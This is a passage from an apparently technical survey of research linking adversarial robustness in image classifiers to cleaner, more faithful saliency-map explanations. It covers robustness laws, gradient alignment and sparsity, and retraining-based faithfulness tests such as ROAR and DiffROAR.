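1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. In many dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost every data point, so it is unlikely to output +1 and −1 where the labels require them. Its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The assumption that data behave in this way is called isoperimetry.
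2. Round the parameters finely. A model with p parameters of limited size then represents roughly eᵖ different functions.
3. Multiply the two numbers. The chance that any of the functions fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

A model can fit the labels of n training examples with about n parameters, but it needs about nd to keep its Lipschitz constant L near 1, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST's 784 pixels, a model with n parameters would have an L of at least about √784 = 28. The bound is nearly the best possible, since Bubeck and Sellke also describe a robust function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right sign around each.

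"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion it calls "highly speculative". Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the paper assumes an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts that a robust model needs between one and ten million parameters, while the experiments suggest between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, the paper estimates 10 to 100 billion, more than the robustly trained networks of the time had.

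The law applies only to a model that fits its training labels so closely that it must have memorized some of the noise in them. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early might avoid the law's conclusion. A readable model such as a small decision tree or a points system usually cannot memorize noise, so the law does not imply that it must grow to become robust.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly the law applies to large models. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions of the law for less tightly concentrated data, mixed populations, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another. It also cites work on a family of models that remain non-robust however many parameters they have,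 so extra parameters may be necessary but not sufficient.

Two other results from 2026 restate the law in terms of the other meanings of complexity. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, counts bends instead of parameters. The networks are piecewise linear, so each one bends only along certain planes. If a network with k distinct bends fits noisy labels, L must be at least of order √(n/(k + 1)), up to a logarithmic factor. Redundant units don't change this bound. A function that fits noisy labels without being steep therefore needs many bends, each of them slight, because no bend can change the slope by more than 2L.

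von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They do so because anyone can rescale a classifier's scores, and with them its Lipschitz constant, without moving the boundary, as happened to the saturated lender. They measure complexity by the logarithm of the number of classifiers under consideration. In base 2, this is the number of bits it takes to pick one classifier from the list, so one can read it as a length of description. A classifier that overfits noisy data and also keeps a large average distance must come from a list whose logarithm is of order nd.

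The theorem again does not apply to short trees. Suppose a lender has data on 1,000 past applicants, with 20 features and 100 possible thresholds for each feature. There are about 64 million trees with two splits, so 26 bits are enough to specify one. The theorem assumes that the logarithm of the number of possible models is at least the number of training examples, which is 1,000 here.

All these laws concern the fit to training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, showed that robustness on new inputs can require a far larger network. If opposite classes are well separated, a network with about nd parameters can robustly classify a training set of n points in d dimensions. But for some problems, any network with low robust error on new inputs must have a size exponential in d, even though a single flat plane separates the classes.

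Their construction enlarges the three-point example by arranging points in a grid over the first d − 1 features. The last feature is slightly above ½ for positive points and slightly below ½ for negative ones, so an ordinary classifier checks only that feature. An attacker with a tiny budget can erase the difference, so a robust classifier must store the label of every grid position. With ten positions along each axis and d = 11, there are ten billion labels, which a small tree could not store either.

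The result depends on the labels being arbitrary. If all the positive points were in the left half of the grid, a one-line rule would be robust. Li and colleagues also show that when data vary in only k independent ways, an upper bound on the size grows exponentially with k instead of d, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For digits, where estimates put k at about 10, this makes the bound much smaller, though it is still exponential.

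In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) examined how the number of parameters needed to fit a training set robustly changes with the perturbation budget. They define ρ as the budget divided by half the smallest distance between points of different classes. In the three-point example, with distances measured in ℓ∞, ρ is 0.2 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.4 at a budget of 0.2. For n examples with d features, robustness needs no extra parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, when ρ is below 1/(5n√d). This guarantee covers only very small budgets. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, the limit on ρ is 0.000002.

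Kim and colleagues proved that, at larger ratios ρ, some datasets need a first layer with at least ρ² × min(n − 1, d) units under an ℓ2 budget. With n = 60,000 examples of d = 784 pixels, that is 8 units at ρ = 0.1 and 196 at ρ = 0.5. These are worst cases, and a real dataset may need fewer.

### Lower curvature near the data

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss surface, the graph of the loss as the input changes. They also trained networks by penalizing curvature directly and reported robustness comparable to that from adversarial training.

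A gradient explanation stays accurate over a wider area around an input when the loss has lower curvature. The explanation relies on a linear approximation, which for a change δ to the input omits a term of about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and describes its curvature. With one feature and a change of 0.2, the omitted term is 0.2 if the curvature is 10 and 0.02 if it is 1. Low curvature does not help, however, if the gradient is masked, as it is in the lender's saturated model.

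A model's output surface can be flatter near the data even when its decision boundary bends more. In the three-point example, the line y = 0.15 cuts through all three squares. The robust tree has two boundary lines, but both run through the gaps between the squares, so its output is constant within each square. Shmalo's gentle functions similarly have many bends, none of them sharp.

Mądry and colleagues' sketch compares a robust boundary with the simplest accurate one, but ordinary training may not find the simplest and may instead produce a boundary that twists to fit individual training examples. In a two-dimensional experiment in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training gave a boundary that oscillated less than the one from ordinary training. Hardening can therefore simplify an overfitted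 network, even on a problem where the simplest robust classifier is more complicated than a rule someone could write by hand.

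## Adversarially trained image classifiers and their cleaner saliency maps

The best-known evidence that hardening a model can make it easier to explain was an unexpected result from a study of robustness's drawbacks in image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, for standard and adversarially trained networks, on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object in the picture, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display.

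They then attacked the networks with budgets far larger than those used in training. On the simplified ImageNet, for example, the ℓ2 budget was 40 instead of 1. Attacks on a standard network produced images that still looked like the originals with noise added, while attacks on an adversarially trained network often produced images that looked like members of another class. This is also some evidence against gradient masking, because following the gradient led to an image that belonged on the other side of the boundary.

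A year later, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) examined the representations in adversarially trained networks, which are the lists of numbers that the later layers compute from an image. These representations were approximately invertible, so one can work back from the numbers to a picture resembling the original.

Kaur and colleagues coined the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for these findings. The name now has several meanings, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Some researchers mean that the gradient highlights pixels a person would consider relevant. Others mean that following the gradient repeatedly produces a recognisable object. Srinivas et al. also include the sharper look of SmoothGrad maps. A saliency map is an explanation only in the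 first sense, and early work judged by eye whether the highlighted pixels were relevant.

### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how robustness can change what a classifier relies on. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

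With d = 100 and η = 0.3, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 towards the wrong class. The average then has mean −0.3y, and its sign is almost always wrong. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which does not change its sign.

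| Classifier | Features used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 100 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 1 | 95% | 95% |

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ at this budget. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

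The factor of 19 comes from counting conflicts. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features come from the other. Suppose a classifier follows the strong feature in a fraction q of such conflicts. It then misclassifies 0.05q of all clean examples. After the attack, the weak features resemble those of the wrong class in every example, so 95% of examples are conflicts, and the classifier gets 0.95q of them right. That is 19 times its clean errors. (The full proof also has to cover examples in which both kinds of feature mislead.)

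The robust classifier is easier to explain because each decision depends on the value of one feature, which is the only bright entry in its saliency map. The standard classifier can also be described briefly, as an average of the other hundred features, but they all have the same small weight, so nobody can single out a few that decided a case. Averaged together, these weak features are good evidence about the label. The robust classifier doesn't use them and makes about one error in 20, compared with one in 740 for the standard classifier.

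In the legibility hypothesis's terms, the weak features are non-robust and the strong one is robust. The inference that a robust feature is also visible to people again depends on the perturbation budget, which is meant to contain only changes that people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues regarded their gradient experiments as exploratory.

They also tested the idea on real data, using a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the better-correlated pixels, so adversarial training wasn't necessary in this case.

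### Why an ℓ∞ budget favours sparse weights

For a linear model, the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the score be w·x, with the label again +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the model is right, and the attacker wants to make it as small as possible:

1. Changing the input by δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature.
2. Each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever the others are. The most harmful choice is to move the feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which is δᵢ = −yε sgn(wᵢ).
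3. That choice takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin. Adding up the features gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. In the lender's points system, an applicant who can change her savings by $1,000 and her cards by one gains 2 + 5 = 7 points, the ℓ1 norm of those two weights.

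A feature's strength, aᵢ, is the average of yxᵢ. Each unit of weight with the right sign adds aᵢ to the average margin, but the attacker can now subtract ε, so a feature helps only if its strength exceeds ε. In the artificial dataset, the strong feature has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and each weak one has 0.3. When ε is 0.6, a unit of weight on the strong feature raises the average margin under attack by 0.3, and a unit on a weak feature lowers it by 0.3. Without an attacker, both would raise the margin. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training finds the single-feature solution for one type of linear classifier, but the proof requires the weak features' strength, η, to be at least 4/√d, which is 0.4 here.

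In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that one step of adversarial training on a one-layer model shrinks the weights of weak features on average, in proportion to how far the perturbation bound ε exceeds the features' strength. The result requires these features, as a group, to be independent of the rest once the label is known, and it does not describe the finished model.

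In linear models, sparse weights produce sparse explanations. Integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each entry of that average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. A linear model's gradient equals its weights at every point, so a feature with zero weight gets zero attribution.

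Chalasani and colleagues found the same effect in practice for logistic regression on tabular mushroom and spam data, and for convolutional networks on MNIST and clothing images. In every experiment, they could choose a perturbation budget that made attributions sparser with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The tabular results are useful because much of the other evidence comes from images. Sparser attributions are also easier to read, for example when a loan officer sees an explanation that names three columns instead of thirty.

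They also compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, the standard way to make weights sparse. The penalty did almost as well for logistic regression but much worse for the deep networks at similar clean accuracy, which suggests that sparse explanations of a deep network do not simply come from sparse weights.

The choice of norm also matters. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Moving from all the weight on one feature, (1, 0), to an even split between two, (½, ½), leaves the ℓ1 norm at 1 but lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71. Training against an ℓ2 attacker therefore favours spreading weight over several equally good features, rather than making the weights sparse. Tsipras and colleagues nevertheless saw recognisable objects emerge when they attacked networks trained with either norm, which suggests that cleaner maps are not just sparser maps.

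### Gradient size and sparsity in two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extended the argument from linear models to networks with one hidden layer. They start from a way of rewriting adversarial training. Let the labels be 0 and 1, let f(x) lie between them, and let the loss be |f(x) − y|. For an example with label 0, the worst loss within the budget is the highest value that f reaches nearby, which one can split into two parts:

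$$\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} f(x') = f(x) + \varepsilon\cdot\frac{\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} f(x') - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

The first part is the ordinary loss. The fraction is the steepest rise in f per unit of budget, or the steepest fall for label 1. The average of these fractions over the data is called the nonlocal total variation, so adversarial training with this loss adds a penalty of ε times the nonlocal total variation to the ordinary loss. As ε shrinks, the fraction approaches a norm of the gradient of f. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries of the saliency map. In a linear model the gradient is w, so the norm is again the penalty ‖w‖₁.

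Their main theorem concerns networks trained with this penalty and with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. The number of examples n and the number of hidden units grow without limit while both penalties shrink to zero at matched rates. One permitted schedule uses n hidden units and sets both ε and the weight-decay strength to n to the power −1/3, which makes them 0.01 for a million examples. A subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all classifiers that have it, minimizes

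$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here μ is the density of the data, α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget, and the Barron semi-norm [f]_𝓑 measures how large a network's parameters must be to represent f. In the limit, when several classifiers are equally accurate, adversarial training selects one whose gradients have small absolute entries on average.

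The two-dimensional experiment from the previous section was designed to show this. Labels in a central square were random with equal odds, so no boundary there was better than another. The boundary inside the square ran roughly diagonally with an ℓ2 budget, but with an ℓ∞ budget it ran partly parallel to the axes, where the gradient has a single nonzero entry.

The theorem covers only two classes and one hidden layer, and it requires weight decay and the budget to shrink to zero in proportion. The data density must be continuous and positive throughout the region considered, which excludes classes with empty space between them. The theorem's objective matches the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues only for particular losses, and the usual cross-entropy loss is not one of them. Because the budget goes to zero, the theorem does not directly predict results for a fixed budget such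 as 8/255, a common choice for photographs.

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in larger networks, with 18 layers on CIFAR10 and 50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the gradient's average ℓ1 norm and raised the share of near-zero entries, though few entries were exactly zero. A small perturbation budget was enough for both effects, with clean accuracy comparable to that of standard training.

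A share of near-zero entries can rise simply because the whole gradient shrinks. To rule this out, they also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. For a gradient g with d entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

and runs from 0, when all entries have the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, the score was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation penalty. Weight decay alone left it at about 0.12. In the larger CIFAR10 network, ℓ2 adversarial training did not raise the score and even lowered it somewhat at larger budgets, as the theory would suggest.

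These differences are modest. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a map with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere has a Hoyer sparsity of 0.12 when k is about 2,390 and 0.20 when k is about 1,980. Independent, normally distributed noise with 3,072 values scores about 0.21. Hoyer sparsity can confirm that ℓ∞ training concentrates the gradient, but distinguishing a picture of a frog from static requires a measure that takes into account where the large entries are.

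### How closely the map resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed comparing the saliency map with the image itself. For an image x and a score with gradient g, they define alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert_2} = \lVert x\rVert_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the two. (This α has nothing to do with the ratio in the theorem above.) For a linear classifier with no constant term, g is the weight vector w, and |x·w|/‖w‖₂ is also the formula for the distance from x to the decision boundary. Alignment and robustness are then the same number.

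For example, a two-pixel image with values (3, 4) is 3 away from the boundary if the weights are (1, 0). If the weights are (3, 4), it is 5 away, the largest distance any weights can give. Since the weights are also the saliency map, the classifier that best protects this image has a saliency map identical to the image.

That holds for ℓ2 distance, which Etmann and colleagues use. In ℓ∞ the distance is |x·w|/‖w‖₁. The copy, (3, 4), now gives 25/7, or about 3.6, while (0, 1) gives 4, so the best map marks only the brightest pixel. Maximising ℓ2 distance therefore gives a clean map that resembles the image, while maximising ℓ∞ distance gives one that is clean because it is sparse.

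The link between robustness and alignment is weaker in neural networks for three reasons. First, distance to the boundary is hard to compute, so Etmann and colleagues approximate it by treating the network as linear around the image, which works only if the network stays nearly linear as far as the boundary. Under that approximation, robustness still equals alignment in a network that uses rectified linear units (ReLUs) and has no constant terms, called biases. Second, this equality holds for the saliency map of the difference between two logits, which may differ from the winning logit's map. Third, most networks have biases, which add a remainder that can be large.

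They tested the link on networks hardened with varying strengths of the gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez favoured. Median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example on both ImageNet and MNIST, though on MNIST it then levelled off. The relation held on average but not always for individual images, and it was stronger in networks that were closer to linear. Someone explaining a single decision therefore cannot assume that a robust prediction comes with a well-aligned map.

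Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on how the image is encoded, so shifting all the brightness values changes the score. Where an image is black, x is zero, so marks there add nothing to x·g but still increase ‖g‖₂, which lowers the score. The measure therefore penalizes a map that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 by marking the empty places where the 8 would have strokes, even though such a map is a good explanation.

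### Gradients that point at the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, offer a geometric explanation of these cleaner maps. They argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearest decision boundary, and that the boundary's normal vector, which is at right angles to it, does so. In a linear classifier, the gradient is always this vector. A ReLU network, however, is linear only within small regions of the input space. The gradient at an image is normal to the boundary the network would have if the linear function in that image's region applied everywhere. The real boundary may lie in another region and have a different normal vector. Attacks that recompute the gradient at every step usually beat one-step attacks, which suggests that this happens often.

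If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, and the nearest boundary point is a distance r away, the gradients at the image and at that point differ by at most λr. Adversarial training lowers curvature, which reduces λ, so the saliency maps of robust networks should describe the nearest boundary better.

Wang and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between the two gradients for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, using attacks to find a nearby boundary point. The distance averaged 8.48 in a standard network and 0.41 in one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Robust networks have smaller gradients, which may explain part of this drop, since the distance between two vectors shrinks when both vectors shrink.

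They also used the rectangles that people have drawn around the objects in these photographs, and computed how much of each map's total weight falls inside the rectangle:

| Explanation method | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary point found | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
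| Integrated gradients from the boundary point | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The robust network does better with every method, but on a second measure, the overlap in area between the rectangle and the positively weighted pixels, both networks scored 0.33 with the plain gradient. The choice of method also matters, since SmoothGrad closes most of the gap between the standard network's 0.47 and the robust network's 0.60 without any adversarial training.

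The rows for the two single gradients do not fit the geometric explanation well. If standard networks had noisy maps because their gradients pointed at the wrong boundary, taking the gradient at the right one should have helped, and it did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation should combine several boundaries, so they propose integrating from the boundary point to the image. Another reading is that hardening changes the boundary itself, and that a standard network's nearest boundary is no more related to the object than its gradient at the image is. Their account has some support within the standard network, where images whose two gradients were closer together also tended to have more weight inside the rectangle (correlation 0.46).

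A network may have used the background, so a map with all its weight on the object is not necessarily faithful. Wang and colleagues add that many of the rectangles are too large or miss relevant objects.

### Off-manifold robustness, and too much of it

Srinivas and colleagues explain why the boundary itself might change. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of inputs. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible picture into another, while moving off it adds something like static. The gradient at any photograph has one part along the manifold and another at right angles to it. If those parts have lengths 3 and 4, the off-manifold part accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. Reducing the off-manifold part's length to 1 lowers that share to 10%.

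They prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold changes. The gradients of a model that is much more robust off the manifold than on it therefore lie almost along the manifold and look like changes to a picture rather than static.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that hardening reduces off-manifold sensitivity more than sensitivity along the manifold because of the training data, even though the attacker's budget is the same in all directions. A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing it raises the loss on real images. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity does not raise this loss, so training does that first. They do not have a rigorous proof of this last step.

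They also distinguish the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from the rest, such as a background unrelated to the class. The best possible classifier ignores the rest, so its gradients should highlight only the signal. In one test they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained one. In some datasets, however, the background helps predict the class, so even the best classifier's map will highlight it.

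To measure alignment, they compared each network's gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the change that would make the image more probable. They used a standard measure of visual similarity for the comparison. As they hardened CIFAR10 networks more strongly, with several methods, the results passed through three stages:

- With weak hardening, networks were accurate but sensitive to off-manifold changes, and their gradients looked like noise.
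- With intermediate hardening, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Similarity to the diffusion model's output peaked here.
- With excessive hardening, networks also lost sensitivity along the manifold. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less aligned again.

Excessive robustness makes gradients less aligned, at least on this measure. The same decline appeared on a version of ImageNet with small images. Something similar happens in the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. Once the attacker's budget reaches 1, the attacker can erase the strong feature too, leaving no useful feature for a gradient to highlight.

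The diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier, whose gradients nobody has. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) also notes that an image can be changed towards a given class in countless meaningful ways, so a gradient could differ from the diffusion model's output and still make sense to a person. The study asks whether aligned gradients lead to robustness, as well as the reverse. According to Srinivas and colleagues, training a network to have aligned gradients can make it more robust.

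The manifold account and the theorem of Lunk and colleagues explain different properties of gradients, so their opposite assumptions about data conflict less than they seem to. The manifold account assumes that images lie on a thin surface, while the theorem requires them to fill the whole region. The theorem predicts sparse gradients under ℓ∞ training. The manifold account predicts gradients that look like parts of a picture under any norm, and Srinivas and colleagues observed such gradients with ℓ2 training.

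The manifold account and the artificial dataset have different implications for whether a cleaner map requires lower accuracy. In the dataset, hardening removes features that predict the label, so the map becomes simpler only as accuracy falls. On the manifold account, hardening first removes sensitivity that was never useful, so the map improves without a loss of accuracy until that sensitivity is gone. The evidence from photographs supports the manifold account at small budgets. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks trained with a low budget already had aligned gradients, with clean accuracy comparable to that of standard networks, and Lunk and colleagues found the same for sparsity. At larger budgets the artificial dataset is the better guide, since Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy declined as they strengthened the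 attack used in training. The low-budget networks were not highly robust, however, so someone who needs strong protection as well as a clean map may still have to give up some accuracy.

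## Whether robust models' explanations are more faithful

A saliency map can look sensible and have little to do with the model. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, give the example of Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, two older methods that alter the gradient and produce sharp pictures. Later work proved that both partly reconstruct the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. The cleaner maps of adversarially trained networks might be equally uninformative.

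One quick check of a saliency map is to replace the network's learned parameters with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it cannot describe what the network learned. According to *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), the plain input gradient passes this check on images, while Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input fail it. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it ranks the pixels correctly.

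### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers use four kinds of test to judge the ranking itself:

- Localisation tests, like the one that Wang and colleagues used, compare the map with a hand-drawn rectangle around the object. In the Pointing Game, a map passes if its highest-ranked pixel falls inside. A stricter test draws a second rectangle around the map's bright region and requires the overlap to exceed half of the total area that the two rectangles cover.
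- Deletion blanks the highest-ranked pixels step by step and records the network's probability for the class. The probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.
- Remove and Retrain (ROAR) blanks the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the result and measures how far accuracy falls. Keep and Retrain (KAR) blanks the lowest-ranked pixels, which should do little harm.
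- Planted-signal tests use artificial images in which the researchers know which pixels carry information about the label.

Localisation tests cannot detect a network that relies on the background. Deletion tests can mislead because a half-blanked photograph resembles nothing in the training data, so the predicted probability may fall simply because the image is strange.

Retraining removes that problem, but it measures whether the pixels contain information about the label, not whether the original network used them. Suppose the hypothetical lender's records list savings in both dollars and euros, and its model uses only the dollar column. An explanation that ranks this column first is correct. But when ROAR deletes the column and retrains the model, the retrained model uses the euro column and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

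### Nine explanation methods on twelve networks

Most early comparisons of robust and standard networks used a single explanation method. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, tried nine. They took five designs of convolutional network for ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and added two networks trained with AdvProp, a method that mixes clean and adversarial images. The explanation methods fall into three groups:

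- Gradient-based methods are the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's contribution across many combinations of the other pixels.
- CAM-based methods, CAM and Grad-CAM, combine the activations in the last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap.
- Perturbation-based methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. The study used four of these.

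The test for each pair of networks used 2,000 photographs that both classified correctly. It excluded photographs in which the object's bounding box covered more than half the picture, because large objects make it hard to tell good maps from bad ones. On ImageNet, even a map that is just a blurred spot in the centre achieves about 52% localisation accuracy.

| Test | Gradient-based | CAM-based | Perturbation-based |
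|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | Robust networks better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Stricter localisation | Robust networks better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Deletion | Robust networks better | Robust networks better | Robust networks better |
| Insertion | Standard networks better | Standard networks better | Standard networks better |

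The Deletion and Insertion tests contradict each other, which Nourelahi and colleagues attribute to differences in the networks' confidence. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, gave its chosen class an average probability of 0.89 after standard training and 0.56 after adversarial training. If both versions had equally good maps and the probability fell in a straight line to zero as pixels were removed, the area under the Deletion curve would be 0.445 for the standard network and 0.28 for the robust one. A lower Deletion score is better, so the robust network would seem better. Insertion would give the same two areas, but a higher Insertion score is better, so the standard network would seem better. Across networks, mean confidence and mean Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence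 differs.

Adversarial training improved localisation only for gradient-based methods. CAM heatmaps may be too coarse to show the pixel-level noise that it removes. They also localise objects better in general. Averaged over the ten standard and adversarially trained networks, Grad-CAM scored 62% on the stricter test, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. Someone who only wants to see roughly which part of an image a network used can therefore apply Grad-CAM to a standard network instead of hardening it, which lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76% to 56%.

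Both AdvProp networks localised objects better than the standard network, though worse than the adversarially trained one. The more accurate of the two on clean images scored 77% on them and a reported 69% under attack, compared with 36% under attack for the adversarially trained network. But the attack took only seven steps, and a result so far above that of ordinary adversarial training should be checked for gradient masking before anyone relies on it.

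Nourelahi and colleagues think one of the most objective ways to test a saliency map is to measure whether it improves people's performance on a task, but a human study of every combination would have cost too much. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's pilot study, participants saw altered digits rather than saliency maps. It is therefore unclear whether a robust network's saliency map helps people make better decisions.

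### Retraining tests and the cost in accuracy

Kim and colleagues applied ROAR and KAR to small convolutional networks they had trained on CIFAR10 with many different perturbation budgets. For each network, they blanked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks at each level, and subtracted the score of a random ranking. Networks trained against stronger attacks scored better on both tests, except when the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks was tested with KAR. Multiplying the gradient by the input improved the scores further, even though that method fails the check with random parameters, so the tests give conflicting results about which explanations are good.

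The scores also rose almost steadily as clean accuracy fell, with the same exception. Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone cannot produce interpretable gradients without losing accuracy. ℓ2 training lost less accuracy than ℓ∞ training for a given ROAR score, but more for a given KAR score. This suggests that ℓ2 maps are better at identifying important pixels and ℓ∞ maps at identifying unimportant ones.

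A stronger training attack both lowers accuracy and improves explanations, so the lower accuracy need not be what improves them. The result is also consistent with the finding that small budgets sharpen maps with little loss of accuracy, because accuracy can fall slowly at first as the budget grows. The study's standard network reached only 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR10, where larger networks reach 95%, so the trade-off may be different for better classifiers.

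Shah and colleagues made the retraining test more direct by comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom. They trained one new network on images that kept only the highest-ranked k% of pixels and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked k%, and then took the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels ranked as unimportant are the more informative ones.

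Standard networks did surprisingly badly. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, their gradients were generally no better than a random ranking. On CIFAR10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, their scores were negative whenever k was below 40%. They scored above zero throughout only on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Adversarially trained networks had mostly positive scores on all four datasets, and a larger training budget raised those scores. On SVHN with k at 10%, the adversarially trained networks beat standard networks by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

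Part of this advantage could come from the masks. An adversarially trained network's map tends to follow the object's outline, so the pixels that survive masking form a silhouette. A retrained network can learn to recognise an aeroplane from that shape even if the colours inside it carry no information. Comparing top with bottom reduces this problem because the blanked areas in the second set of images also form a silhouette, but the two effects may not cancel.

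### Planted signals and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST to avoid guessing which pixels matter. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed square pattern, which is irrelevant. The digit appears at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

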